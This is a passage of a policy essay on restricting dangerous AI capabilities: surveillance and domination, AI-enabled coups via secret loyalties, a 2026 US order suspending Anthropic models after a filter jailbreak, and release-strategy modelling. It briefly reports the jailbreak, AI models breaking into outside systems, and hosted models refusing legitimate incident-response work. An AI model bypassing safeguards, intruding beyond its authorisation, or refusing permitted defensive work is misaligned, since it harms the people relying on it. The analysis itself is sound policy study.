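A government could also build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom considers this because a monitoring network would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. He concedes that even an idle system may make oppression more likely. A republican would object more strongly, because a government that could start watching everyone tomorrow is already in the position of the kindly master.

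Narrower measures would reduce some of the risk. Bostrom suggests that governments could restrict DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies that make it to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA. This rule would intrude only on people who order DNA, but it would not help against a bomb that could be made from glass and a battery. The case for watching everyone therefore depends on technologies so easy to make that guarding any material or machine would be pointless. As far as anyone knows, nobody has found such a technology yet.

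### Watching without interfering

The historian Quentin Skinner argues that people lose liberty as soon as someone has the power to read their emails, because this "leaves us at the mercy of arbitrary power" (quoted in *Nothing to hide, nothing to fear retorts*, 2014). By this argument, even someone who obeys the law and never hears from a freedom officer has lost liberty.

Hoye and Monaghan (2018), in *Surveillance, freedom and the republic*, apply the same idea to mass surveillance by states and companies. They call indiscriminate state surveillance "ipso facto dominating," meaning it dominates by its nature. Citizens have to ingratiate themselves with the watchers by following rules that the law barely states. They also think the usual republican remedies are no longer adequate for surveillance. Republicans often rely on institutions to compete with and check one another, but surveillance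 spans institutions. They argue that competition increases domination when everyone can watch cheaply.

If Hoye and Monaghan are right, spreading surveillance cannot solve the problem of surveillance. A hundred neighbors who can all spy on one another are in much the same position as the hundred with deadly devices. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher tends to agree, but notes that some activists expect the opposite and hope to keep governments honest by turning the cameras on them. Danaher is less convinced by Hoye and Monaghan's claim that surveillance networks are so tangled that no particular agent dominates. Pettit's theory allows groups and organizations to be agents, so a republican can still hold an agency or a company responsible.

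Republicans don't have to object to every surveillance power, however. Horňanová (2024), in *How to be free when the state is watching?*, agrees that a state's capacity for mass surveillance dominates its citizens even if the state never uses it. But police and judges interfere with people every day without dominating them, provided the law sets the conditions and others can review and punish what they do. Horňanová would put surveillance under similar controls and would also like citizens to be able to refuse it. A right to refuse would ruin a system for catching mass murderers, because the murderers would use it, so any control over such a system has to be collective.

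Smith (2020), in *A Neo-Republican Theory of Just State Surveillance*, argues that private attempts to block state surveillance with technology may be wrong, because the state can use surveillance to prevent domination. Smith also sees the state's close partnership with technology companies as a serious potential source of domination. As a remedy, Smith proposes legal liability rules that would give those companies a reason to side with civil society groups in protecting people's privacy.

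This defense of surveillance under public control works well for DNA orders, where a court could examine each refusal, but it is much less convincing for the freedom tag. Citizens control their government partly by organizing against it, and a government that can see every meeting can stop them. The tag would therefore weaken the public control that might make it acceptable.

### When a few people hold the strongest AI

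Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine what the holders of a restricted capability might do with it. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields most important for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials, and that even an established democracy would not be safe.

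A coup normally needs many helpers. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to turn up for work, and any of them may refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove this protection:

- Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Somebody could build AI systems with secret loyalties. A whole workforce of AI systems may derive from a few originals, so it would be enough to corrupt those.
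- A few officials or executives could keep the strongest capabilities to themselves and use them to gain power until they can stage a coup.

*AI-Enabled Coups* also argues that such a regime could be unusually hard to remove. A summary of the argument, *AI-enabled coups*, explains that strikes and civil disobedience would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs, and that the rulers could replace even their own supporters. In Lovett and Pettit's terms, the people would no longer be a team capable of resisting the government.

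Restricting a capability makes exclusive access to it more likely, so a policy meant to stop murderers could help someone seize power. Davidson and colleagues advise AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several other bodies. They want governments to oversee the companies more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Such sharing is a limited form of diffusion. A legislature or rival company with a comparable system might detect a coup plot and resist it, even if the general public never has the capability. Nobody has yet tried a coup of this kind, so any estimate of its probability is a guess.

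### The order of June 12

In June 2026 the United States government showed that it could get a leading AI model switched off worldwide. On June 9 Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with filters to block dangerous requests.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop giving any foreign national access to either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to tell its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

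The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export license and takes effect at once, without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal authority plausible but notes that nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before. It is very unclear whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export, since the weights never leave the company's servers.

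Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreign nationals from every country. A lawsuit followed on June 23.

The government had a serious reason to act. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had bypassed Fable's filters and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic says the underlying model finds and exploits such flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, so public safety depended heavily on the filters. Anthropic also thinks someone will probably find a general way around them eventually. According to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem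 or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Officials who learn of such risks can't wait months for a public consultation, and publishing the bypass method could have taught it to attackers.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious the problem was. It reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one exploit. If so, the order kept very little from attackers, who could have used a Chinese model that Commerce had no power to switch off. Anthropic also reports that Commerce's own testers at CAISI agreed that both the old and the new filters were extraordinarily strong.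 Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product, but the government published nothing that would let others assess how serious the problem was.

On June 26 Commerce allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). It also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The ban on Fable remained. The same day, after a request from the administration, OpenAI said it would limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved.

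Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The company also promised the government expanded early access to future models. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1.

The order alarmed America's allies. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, challenged anyone to find a more trusted partner than Europe (Euronews, 2026). The Commission accepted that governments might need to address serious AI risks, but objected to measures that discriminate against such partners. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. On June 17, he led talks with G7 leaders and technology executives about getting access through trusted partners, according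 to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS to others in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Countries may respond to AI restrictions in the same way, or turn to Chinese models, as the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns. A government that cuts people off gives them a reason to find a substitute, and once they have one, it can no longer restrict them.

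Fable's return left open what the government may do next time. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) notes that the two sides settled through private letters and that nobody published a standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied the government. The Pentagon was also feuding with Anthropic, which it had declared a supply-chain risk in March, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Without published criteria, outsiders can't rule out that Commerce meant to punish the company, though the feud and Hegseth's reaction don't prove it.

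Fable's users, like the American colonists after the repeal of the Stamp Act, have seen a government stop using a power but keep the right to use it. Users abroad also have no vote in American elections.

### Five holders or half a million

Suppose a government confines a capability to five holders, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of gravely abusing it, for instance by helping someone seize power. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9 percent. If each ordinary holder has a one in ten million chance per year of causing mass harm, as in the earlier risk table, about 500,000 ordinary holders would create the same yearly risk. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 40 percent under either arrangement.

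The 1 percent is only an assumption, and the comparison depends heavily on it.

| Each privileged holder's yearly chance of grave abuse | Chance that at least one of five commits it | Number of ordinary holders with the same total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 50,000 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 500,000 |
| 10% | 41% | 5.3 million |

If a hundred million people would otherwise have the capability, disaster is nearly certain every year, so limiting it to five holders is safer even if they are rather untrustworthy. If only 50,000 specialists would ever have it, limiting it to five holders is safer only if each has less than a 0.1 percent chance of abusing it.

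Equal odds don't make two arrangements equally good, because the harms differ. An ordinary holder who succeeds kills a great many people, while a privileged holder might kill hardly anyone and rule everyone. Deaths are final, whereas people have often overthrown or outlived dictators. But if Davidson and colleagues are right about rulers with obedient AI workforces, a future seizure of power might be just as hard to undo.

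The same 4.9 percent can therefore support opposite decisions, depending on the capability. If it lets people break into ordinary computer networks, half a million holders may be the better risk, because a society can recover its files more easily than it can restore democracy. If it lets people start a pandemic, five holders look better, because a disease that nobody can aim is of little use for governing, and the deaths from even one successful attack would be irreversible.

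The odds also leave out the years when nothing goes wrong. In those years, everyone else still lives under five holders who may have the power to interfere with them at will. Most of the half million would be strangers with no demands to make, so the threat from them is closer to danger than to domination. Restriction can therefore reduce people's freedom every year, by an amount that depends on how tightly the law and other institutions constrain the five.

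Five holders can be safer than one. Suppose a lone holder has a 5 percent chance each year of carrying out a grave abuse. Suppose also that with five holders, each one's chance would be only 0.5 percent, because the other four would be capable of exposing or resisting a plot. The total risk would then be about 2.5 percent a year, half that of the lone holder. Sharing among five reduces the total risk only if it cuts each holder's chance to less than about a fifth of the lone holder's. This protection fails if the five conspire, and sharing also gives thieves five places to break into.

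### Making restriction less dominating

Bob could keep Andrea's key without dominating her because she had set the terms. Most people can't set the terms of a security restriction personally, but institutions can do it for them.

Authorities should publish in advance what triggers a restriction and what ends it. Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a possible scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. It would score how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the Amazon technique would have scored very low for added capability, which would have made a worldwide shutdown hard to justify. Companies shouldn't write the rules for when a government can stop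 them, but an agency could adopt a similar scale after public consultation, without revealing how any particular technique works.

People also need a quick appeal to someone outside the agency that restricted them. A judge can examine secret evidence in a closed hearing, so secrecy is a poor reason to refuse an appeal. The judge should be able to choose a milder measure. Rasser (2026) complains in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no proportionate remedies for security problems in AI models. In June, for example, Commerce could have set a deadline for a better filter and limited Fable to known customers in the meantime. Foreign users need a way to appeal too, perhaps through their own governments.

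If several bodies hold the capability, they should not all depend on one supplier. About 200 firms had access to Mythos by early June, but Anthropic could cut off any of them, and the government could make it do so. A few holders with their own copies, answering to different authorities, would be a better check. They might include a rival company, a legislature's technical staff and an allied government's security institute. They would need to store their copies very securely, since a thief could publish a stolen one.

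Outside auditors should inspect both the holders and the enforcers. They could test AI systems for secret loyalties, check who used them and for what, and compare refusals with the published criteria. They should report to an elected body that can change the rules, because openness alone is not enough. In *A Republican Critique of Transparency*, Hall objects to the idea that people with no say in the rules should trust those who watch them merely because the watchers are open about it.

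Emergency orders should expire after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, unless officials justify them again, so that the people under a restriction don't have to fight for its removal. Longer restrictions could be reviewed when the missing defenses are ready. Automatic expiry would be reckless, though, if it allowed a release that nobody could reverse. If a ban on publishing a pathogen's recipe lapsed because a committee missed a deadline, and someone then published the recipe, no later vote could make it secret again. In such cases, officials' emergency powers to search and monitor people should still expire on schedule, but the recipe should stay secret unless an accountable body decides to release it.

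## Choosing how widely and how soon to release

Developers withhold a capability to delay attackers, but withholding it delays defenders too, and not necessarily by the same amount. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model around that difference. A developer already has an AI model that is useful for both attack and defense, and can choose among four options:

- controlled access, where the developer hosts the model or admits only approved users
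- a defender-first window, where selected defenders get the model early and the developer publishes the weights later
- immediate open weights with safeguards, meaning built-in refusals that a skilled user can remove
- immediate open weights with few restrictions

Each option affects three groups differently. If the developer turns away skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organized criminals, they might steal the weights, buy resold access, use a foreign rival's model, or train their own model on the hosted model's answers (distillation). Casual attackers can do none of this, so they cause harm only when access is easy. Defenders range from large companies to volunteers who maintain open-source software, and many also have no good substitute if they are denied access.

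### Who waits longest

Suppose that when a capability is restricted, skilled attackers find substitutes at a rate of s per year, so they wait 1/s years on average, and defenders find them at a rate of d per year. Skilled attackers then have the capability for longer than defenders, on average, exactly when s is greater than d.

Commey uses illustrative rates of 0.95 per year for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they take about 13 and 17 months on average to find a substitute for a restricted capability. After a year of restriction, 61 percent of skilled attackers and 50 percent of defenders would have one. Immediate release would give everyone the capability, adding 39 percentage points for skilled attackers, 50 for defenders, and nearly 100 for casual attackers, who had no other way to get it. Release can therefore narrow the gap between defenders and their most skilled opponents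 while increasing the total harm.

Release can also easily help attackers more than defenders. If attackers found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release would add 82 points for attackers after a year and only 22 for defenders. The capability's usefulness to each side matters too. Releasing a capability that helps attackers five times as much as defenders may benefit attackers more, even if most of them would soon have had it anyway.

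If skilled attackers already have an equivalent model, withholding a new one doesn't limit them. The developer then only has to weigh what defenders would lose if it were withheld against what casual attackers would gain if it were released. But the models have to be equivalent in the particular capability at issue. Another model might be just as good at finding flaws but much worse at turning them into working attacks, as Kimi K3 was in the Chrome test.

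### What a head start is worth

A defender-first window helps only if defenders finish installing their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of m per year and the window lasts t years, the probability of this is

m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t)).

The first factor is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the window never closed, and the second is the chance that either side finishes before it closes.

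In one of Commey's cases, defenders need two years on average (m = 0.5), attackers need three months (s = 4), and the window lasts a year. The probability of a useful head start is 0.11. An endless window would barely raise it, to one in nine, because attackers are eight times as fast.

An example closer to current software uses AISI's estimate that open models lag by four to seven months. The midpoint, 5.5 months, gives s of about 2.2. If defenders need just under five months on average (m = 2.5) and the window lasts six months, the probability is about 0.48. The Centre for Future Generations cites an Epoch AI estimate that the average lag is about three months, which would lower the probability to 0.37.

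These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Commey warns that the lag between release dates is not the same as the time attackers need to get a substitute, since they may steal a model sooner or take longer to start using a published one. The formula also treats the attackers' wait as random, so they sometimes get a substitute in the first week. If they instead always got it after exactly 5.5 months, the probability would be 0.68.

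In the same illustration, doubling the window to a year raises the probability only from 0.48 to 0.53, while doubling the speed of deployment raises it to 0.68. Paying people to test and install fixes may therefore help more than keeping the model private for longer.

Volunteer maintainers of open-source software are probably much slower than the illustration assumes. About seven months after selected defenders got Mythos Preview, maintainers had patched one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. If they had received all the reports on the first day, m would be about 0.2, and a six-month window would succeed about 7 percent of the time. Many reports came later, so the actual figure is higher, but it is still far below 48 percent. Mozilla, by contrast, fixed hundreds of flaws within weeks, so it did get a head start during the same period.

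### How the options compare

Commey compares all four options by calculating the benefits of each minus its harms, giving less weight to later years. The calculation covers 2,048 combinations of thirteen uncertain inputs, including the speed of each side, the harm from casual misuse and how much safeguards hinder legitimate work.

| Option | Share of settings where it does best | Conditions that favor it |
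|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | Moderate misuse, fast attackers, many productive defenders |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | Higher misuse, but wide defensive access still valuable |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | Severe misuse and slow attackers |
| Open weights with few restrictions | 6.8% | Very little misuse |

These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access does best in only 7.7 percent of settings with narrower ranges, but in 32.3 percent with wider ones, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 percent. Many results are also close. The defender-first window does best in 642 settings, but in 118 of them the margin is negligible.

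Casual misuse affects the ranking more than the speed of skilled attackers does. Controlled access ranks first in 2.5 percent of settings in the quarter with the least casual misuse and in 38.2 percent in the quarter with the most. Its share falls from 25.3 percent in the quarter where attackers are slowest relative to defenders to 12.9 percent in the quarter where they are fastest. So supporters of open weights need to show more than that foreign intelligence services will get the capability anyway.

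The simulation is a poor guide to engineered pathogens. Commey gives open release a one-time penalty for losses that persist because nobody can recall the weights. For safeguarded weights, the penalty's central value is 0.38, which is less than the 0.62 in losses from a single year of casual misuse under the least restricted option. A penalty that small may be reasonable for hacking, where victims usually recover, but it is far too low for a capability that could start a pandemic. Raising it above about 0.73 would put controlled access ahead of immediate safeguarded release in the central case.

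### Counting domination as a cost

Commey's calculation accounts for domination in two ways. Surveillance by the provider, dependence on it and exclusion from access all reduce the yearly benefit of controlled access. Political capture, where someone takes over the controlled system for their own ends, counts as a one-time loss, along with security breaches and widespread service failures. The central case sets this loss at zero, so it assumes that nobody captures the provider. The share of settings where controlled access does best falls from 25.8 to 12.7 percent as this loss rises from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest. Institutions that make capture less likely, such as independent auditors or several separate holders, therefore strengthen the case for restriction.

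Republican theorists would object to weighing freedom against other goods, because they see it as a status. A calculation based on expected abuse would treat having a kindly master as a small harm, and a large enough discount on the service could make up for having any master.

The objection points to a real gap, because the expected harm from a takeover, like the odds for the five privileged holders, leaves out the years when nothing goes wrong. A planner could add an estimate of the harm in those years, but any number would be arbitrary. It is better to ask first whether controlled access can be made subject to published rules, appeals and outside inspection, and to reject any version that could have these safeguards but doesn't.

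But a strict ban on trading freedom against safety would be hard to follow. An attacker who can extort a city also dominates people, and people killed in an attack have no status left to protect. In *Republicanism*, Pettit treated non-domination as a goal for the state to promote, which allows the state to accept some domination to prevent more. If the only alternative to an unaccountable gatekeeper is mass death, restriction can be justified, but officials should admit that it makes people less free and keep working to end that loss of freedom.

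People who use open weights can still be dominated, because they depend on others for chips and new versions. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, gives the example of Malaysia, which in 2025 launched what it called sovereign AI, a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips. The government retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Malaysia had its own copy of the weights but still had to worry about both China and the United States.

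### Using the delay

Any delay helps more if defenders know how to use it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's appearance in the best models and its wide availability. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. In an earlier paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) proposed the broader strategy of reducing the harm from a given level of spread as well as influencing how far capabilities spread.

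Toner distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models and controlling a fixed level of capability. The most advanced models need more and more chips, so governments can keep track of the few companies able to build them. A fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, becomes cheaper to build every year. Toner compares controlling it to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and eventually have to watch anyone who owned enough soil. Permanently restricting a fixed capability would become more invasive and less effective.

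Defenders get a longer buffer if developers delay wide release or forecasters identify the danger earlier. If a capability takes 5.5 months to spread and testers see it coming a year in advance, defenders have 17.5 months to prepare instead of 5.5, with no further delay in release. Toner thinks trials of whether AI helps people make biological weapons are valuable partly because they can provide this early warning. She suggests using the time to train infrastructure operators, add new defensive abilities to widely used security products, stockpile protective equipment and plan for recovery.

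Toner doesn't promise that this will be enough, because progress may be too fast, or someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. The buffer also has to last as long as the defense takes to put in place. If that could take 20 years, as refitting buildings might, the developer should either keep the capability closed for much longer or admit that release will come before protection.

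### Releasing some functions and holding back others

An AI model contains many capabilities, and a developer can release some while withholding others. The developer could let everyone use a model to search their own code and draft fixes, but let only identified security teams use it to write working attacks. It could also leave specialized virology out of a general model's training and then publish the weights. Anthropic mentions research with AE Studio on modular training as a promising way to make open models safer. If such methods let developers confine dangerous knowledge to a part of the model they can remove before publication, selective release could work for open weights as well as hosted access.

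Attack and defense can be hard to separate in software. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models, it first tried hosted models from leading companies. These models refused to process the real attack commands that the investigation required, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran the Chinese open model GLM 5.2 on its own hardware to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, as Uren (2026) describes in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. By Hugging Face's account, this took hours instead of the usual days, and no sensitive data left its machines.

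The incident shows that safeguards can block a defender who urgently needs help, but not that everyone needs the weights. Commey suggests either giving critical organizations a vetted, unpublished model to keep on their own machines or setting up an emergency mode in which a provider lifts restrictions for identified responders and logs what they do. The private copy protects better against a hostile provider because it still works if the provider refuses to help.

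Separation is probably easier in biology, because many defenses, such as air filters, don't depend on dangerous knowledge. Vaccine research overlaps more with dangerous work, so developers may need to control access to its tools. A developer should test each separation by trying to recover the withheld function, for example by training the published model on scientific papers. If recovering it takes little effort or money, the developer has in effect released both functions.

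### The 2026 dispute over open weights

American companies and officials publicly argued over these choices in July 2026. On July 16, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on July 22 that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models. It also noted that companies selling closed models stood to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. American officials accused Moonshot of copying US models through large-scale distillation, and the Treasury secretary said sanctions were possible.

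On July 24, Microsoft and dozens of other companies replied with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and Microsoft eventually counted more than 270 signatories. The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified copies are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', that outside researchers can examine open models for weaknesses, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It also says open weights let customers avoid depending on one supplier.

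Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July 27 reply that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and considered open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Anthropic instead called for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Amodei agreed with the letter about competition and customer control but disputed that wide access *necessarily* helps defenders more than attackers, citing the imbalance between attack and defense in biology as a counterexample.

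Critics suspected that Anthropic had a commercial motive for not signing. The Next Web quotes one who said that open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy," and Kai-Fu Lee, who founded an open-model company, found Anthropic's absence more interesting than the signatures. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, considers Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restriction may favor large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. The signatories have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and cloud companies can charge for hosting them. These interests don't settle who is right about the risks, but they are a good reason to have an independent party do the testing.

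Neither side asks for a ban on all open-weight models, so they disagree less than the uproar suggested. Anthropic is most persuasive about pathogens, while the letter is most persuasive about software, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws, provided the fixes reach people. A general claim about whether openness helps defenders cannot settle either case.

Mandatory testing would at least produce evidence about particular models. But MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open models. If so, a company could avoid review by publishing its model's weights. For example, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside company's systems during testing, and Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor. MacCarthy sees no reason why the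 successor should face weaker tests, which seems right.

### Whether a ban could work

Testing has little effect unless somebody can stop the release of a model that fails. A government can do this fairly easily before publication if the developer is within its jurisdiction. Enforcement is much harder after publication or when the developer is abroad. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, says that published weights spread around the world in minutes and that a US ban would stop only legitimate users.

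MacCarthy replies that most people get models through a few large platforms and run them on rented computers, and American law can reach those companies. A ban would drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary users would be less likely to find them. Many people who can download Kimi K3 can't use it without a cloud provider, because Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialized AI chips. But hardware becomes less of an obstacle as developers make smaller versions, and American law still can't reach offshore providers. MacCarthy thinks the solution is to cooperate with China.

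Both may be right about different attackers. A ban that stopped 90 percent of casual hackers would prevent a lot of crime even if every intelligence service ignored it. But suppose the capability could start a pandemic, a hundred million people would have it without a ban, and each had the yearly chance of success used earlier, one in ten million. A ban after publication would then come too late, because even keeping the capability from 90 percent of those people would only lower the yearly risk of disaster from near certainty to 63 percent.

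Restrictions also face legal obstacles. Sharma doubts that a true ban on downloads would be lawful, and notes that the restrictions Congress has enacted apply only to the government's own purchases and systems. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are protected speech but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban on Chinese models would treat a version improved by an American startup or a derivative hosted in Europe.

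So far the United States has not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found in mid-October that the government had not put Chinese open-model companies on its trade blacklist. In November it restricted chips instead. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centers now need a license for advanced chips if they provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule may slow the training of future models, but it doesn't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

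### Making the choice and noticing when it fails

A developer or regulator can turn these considerations into a procedure:

1. Name one capability and a date by which to judge the decision. "Cyber" is too broad, while "writing working attacks on hospital software within the next year" is specific enough.
2. Ask what one successful attack could do. If it could kill millions, defenses are not in place and no equivalent is already public, keep the capability out of any published weights.
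3. Estimate separately how likely skilled attackers, casual attackers and defenders are to have a substitute by that date if the developer withholds the capability.
4. Estimate how quickly the slowest important defenders can turn access into working protection. If they can probably do so before attackers find a substitute, use a defender-first window. End it when an agreed share of systems has protection, and treat the calendar date only as a time for review.
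5. If the window would achieve little, compare continued control with immediate release. Favor safeguarded open weights when society can recover from the likely attacks and many defenders lack a substitute. Drop the safeguards only if they hinder defenders more than they deter casual attackers.
6. Look for a narrower release that gives defenders most of the benefit, and make whoever controls the rest answerable to people outside the organization.
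7. Publish the reasons, except for details that would help an attacker, and state what would reopen the decision. Commey's list includes new foreign weights, a sharp fall in running costs, evidence that people are removing safeguards, and failure to deploy promised protections.

The warning signs depend on the choice.

| Choice | Signs that it is failing | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Attackers have substitutes while defenders wait for approval; the provider cuts people off without reasons or appeal | Admit more defenders, give some their own copies, or release |
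| Defender-first window | Defenders have the model but few systems have the fixes; the weights leak; a rival publishes an equivalent | Pay for deployment, widen access and reconsider the release date |
| Open weights with safeguards | Unskilled attackers use copies with the safeguards removed; refusals stop legitimate security work | Strengthen defenses and change the safeguards in the next model |
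| Open weights with few restrictions | New attackers appear faster than protection spreads | Strengthen defenses and hold back the next model |

Reviewers should look for these signs in actual attacks, refused requests and installed protections, because test scores can't show whether a hospital has fixed its network.
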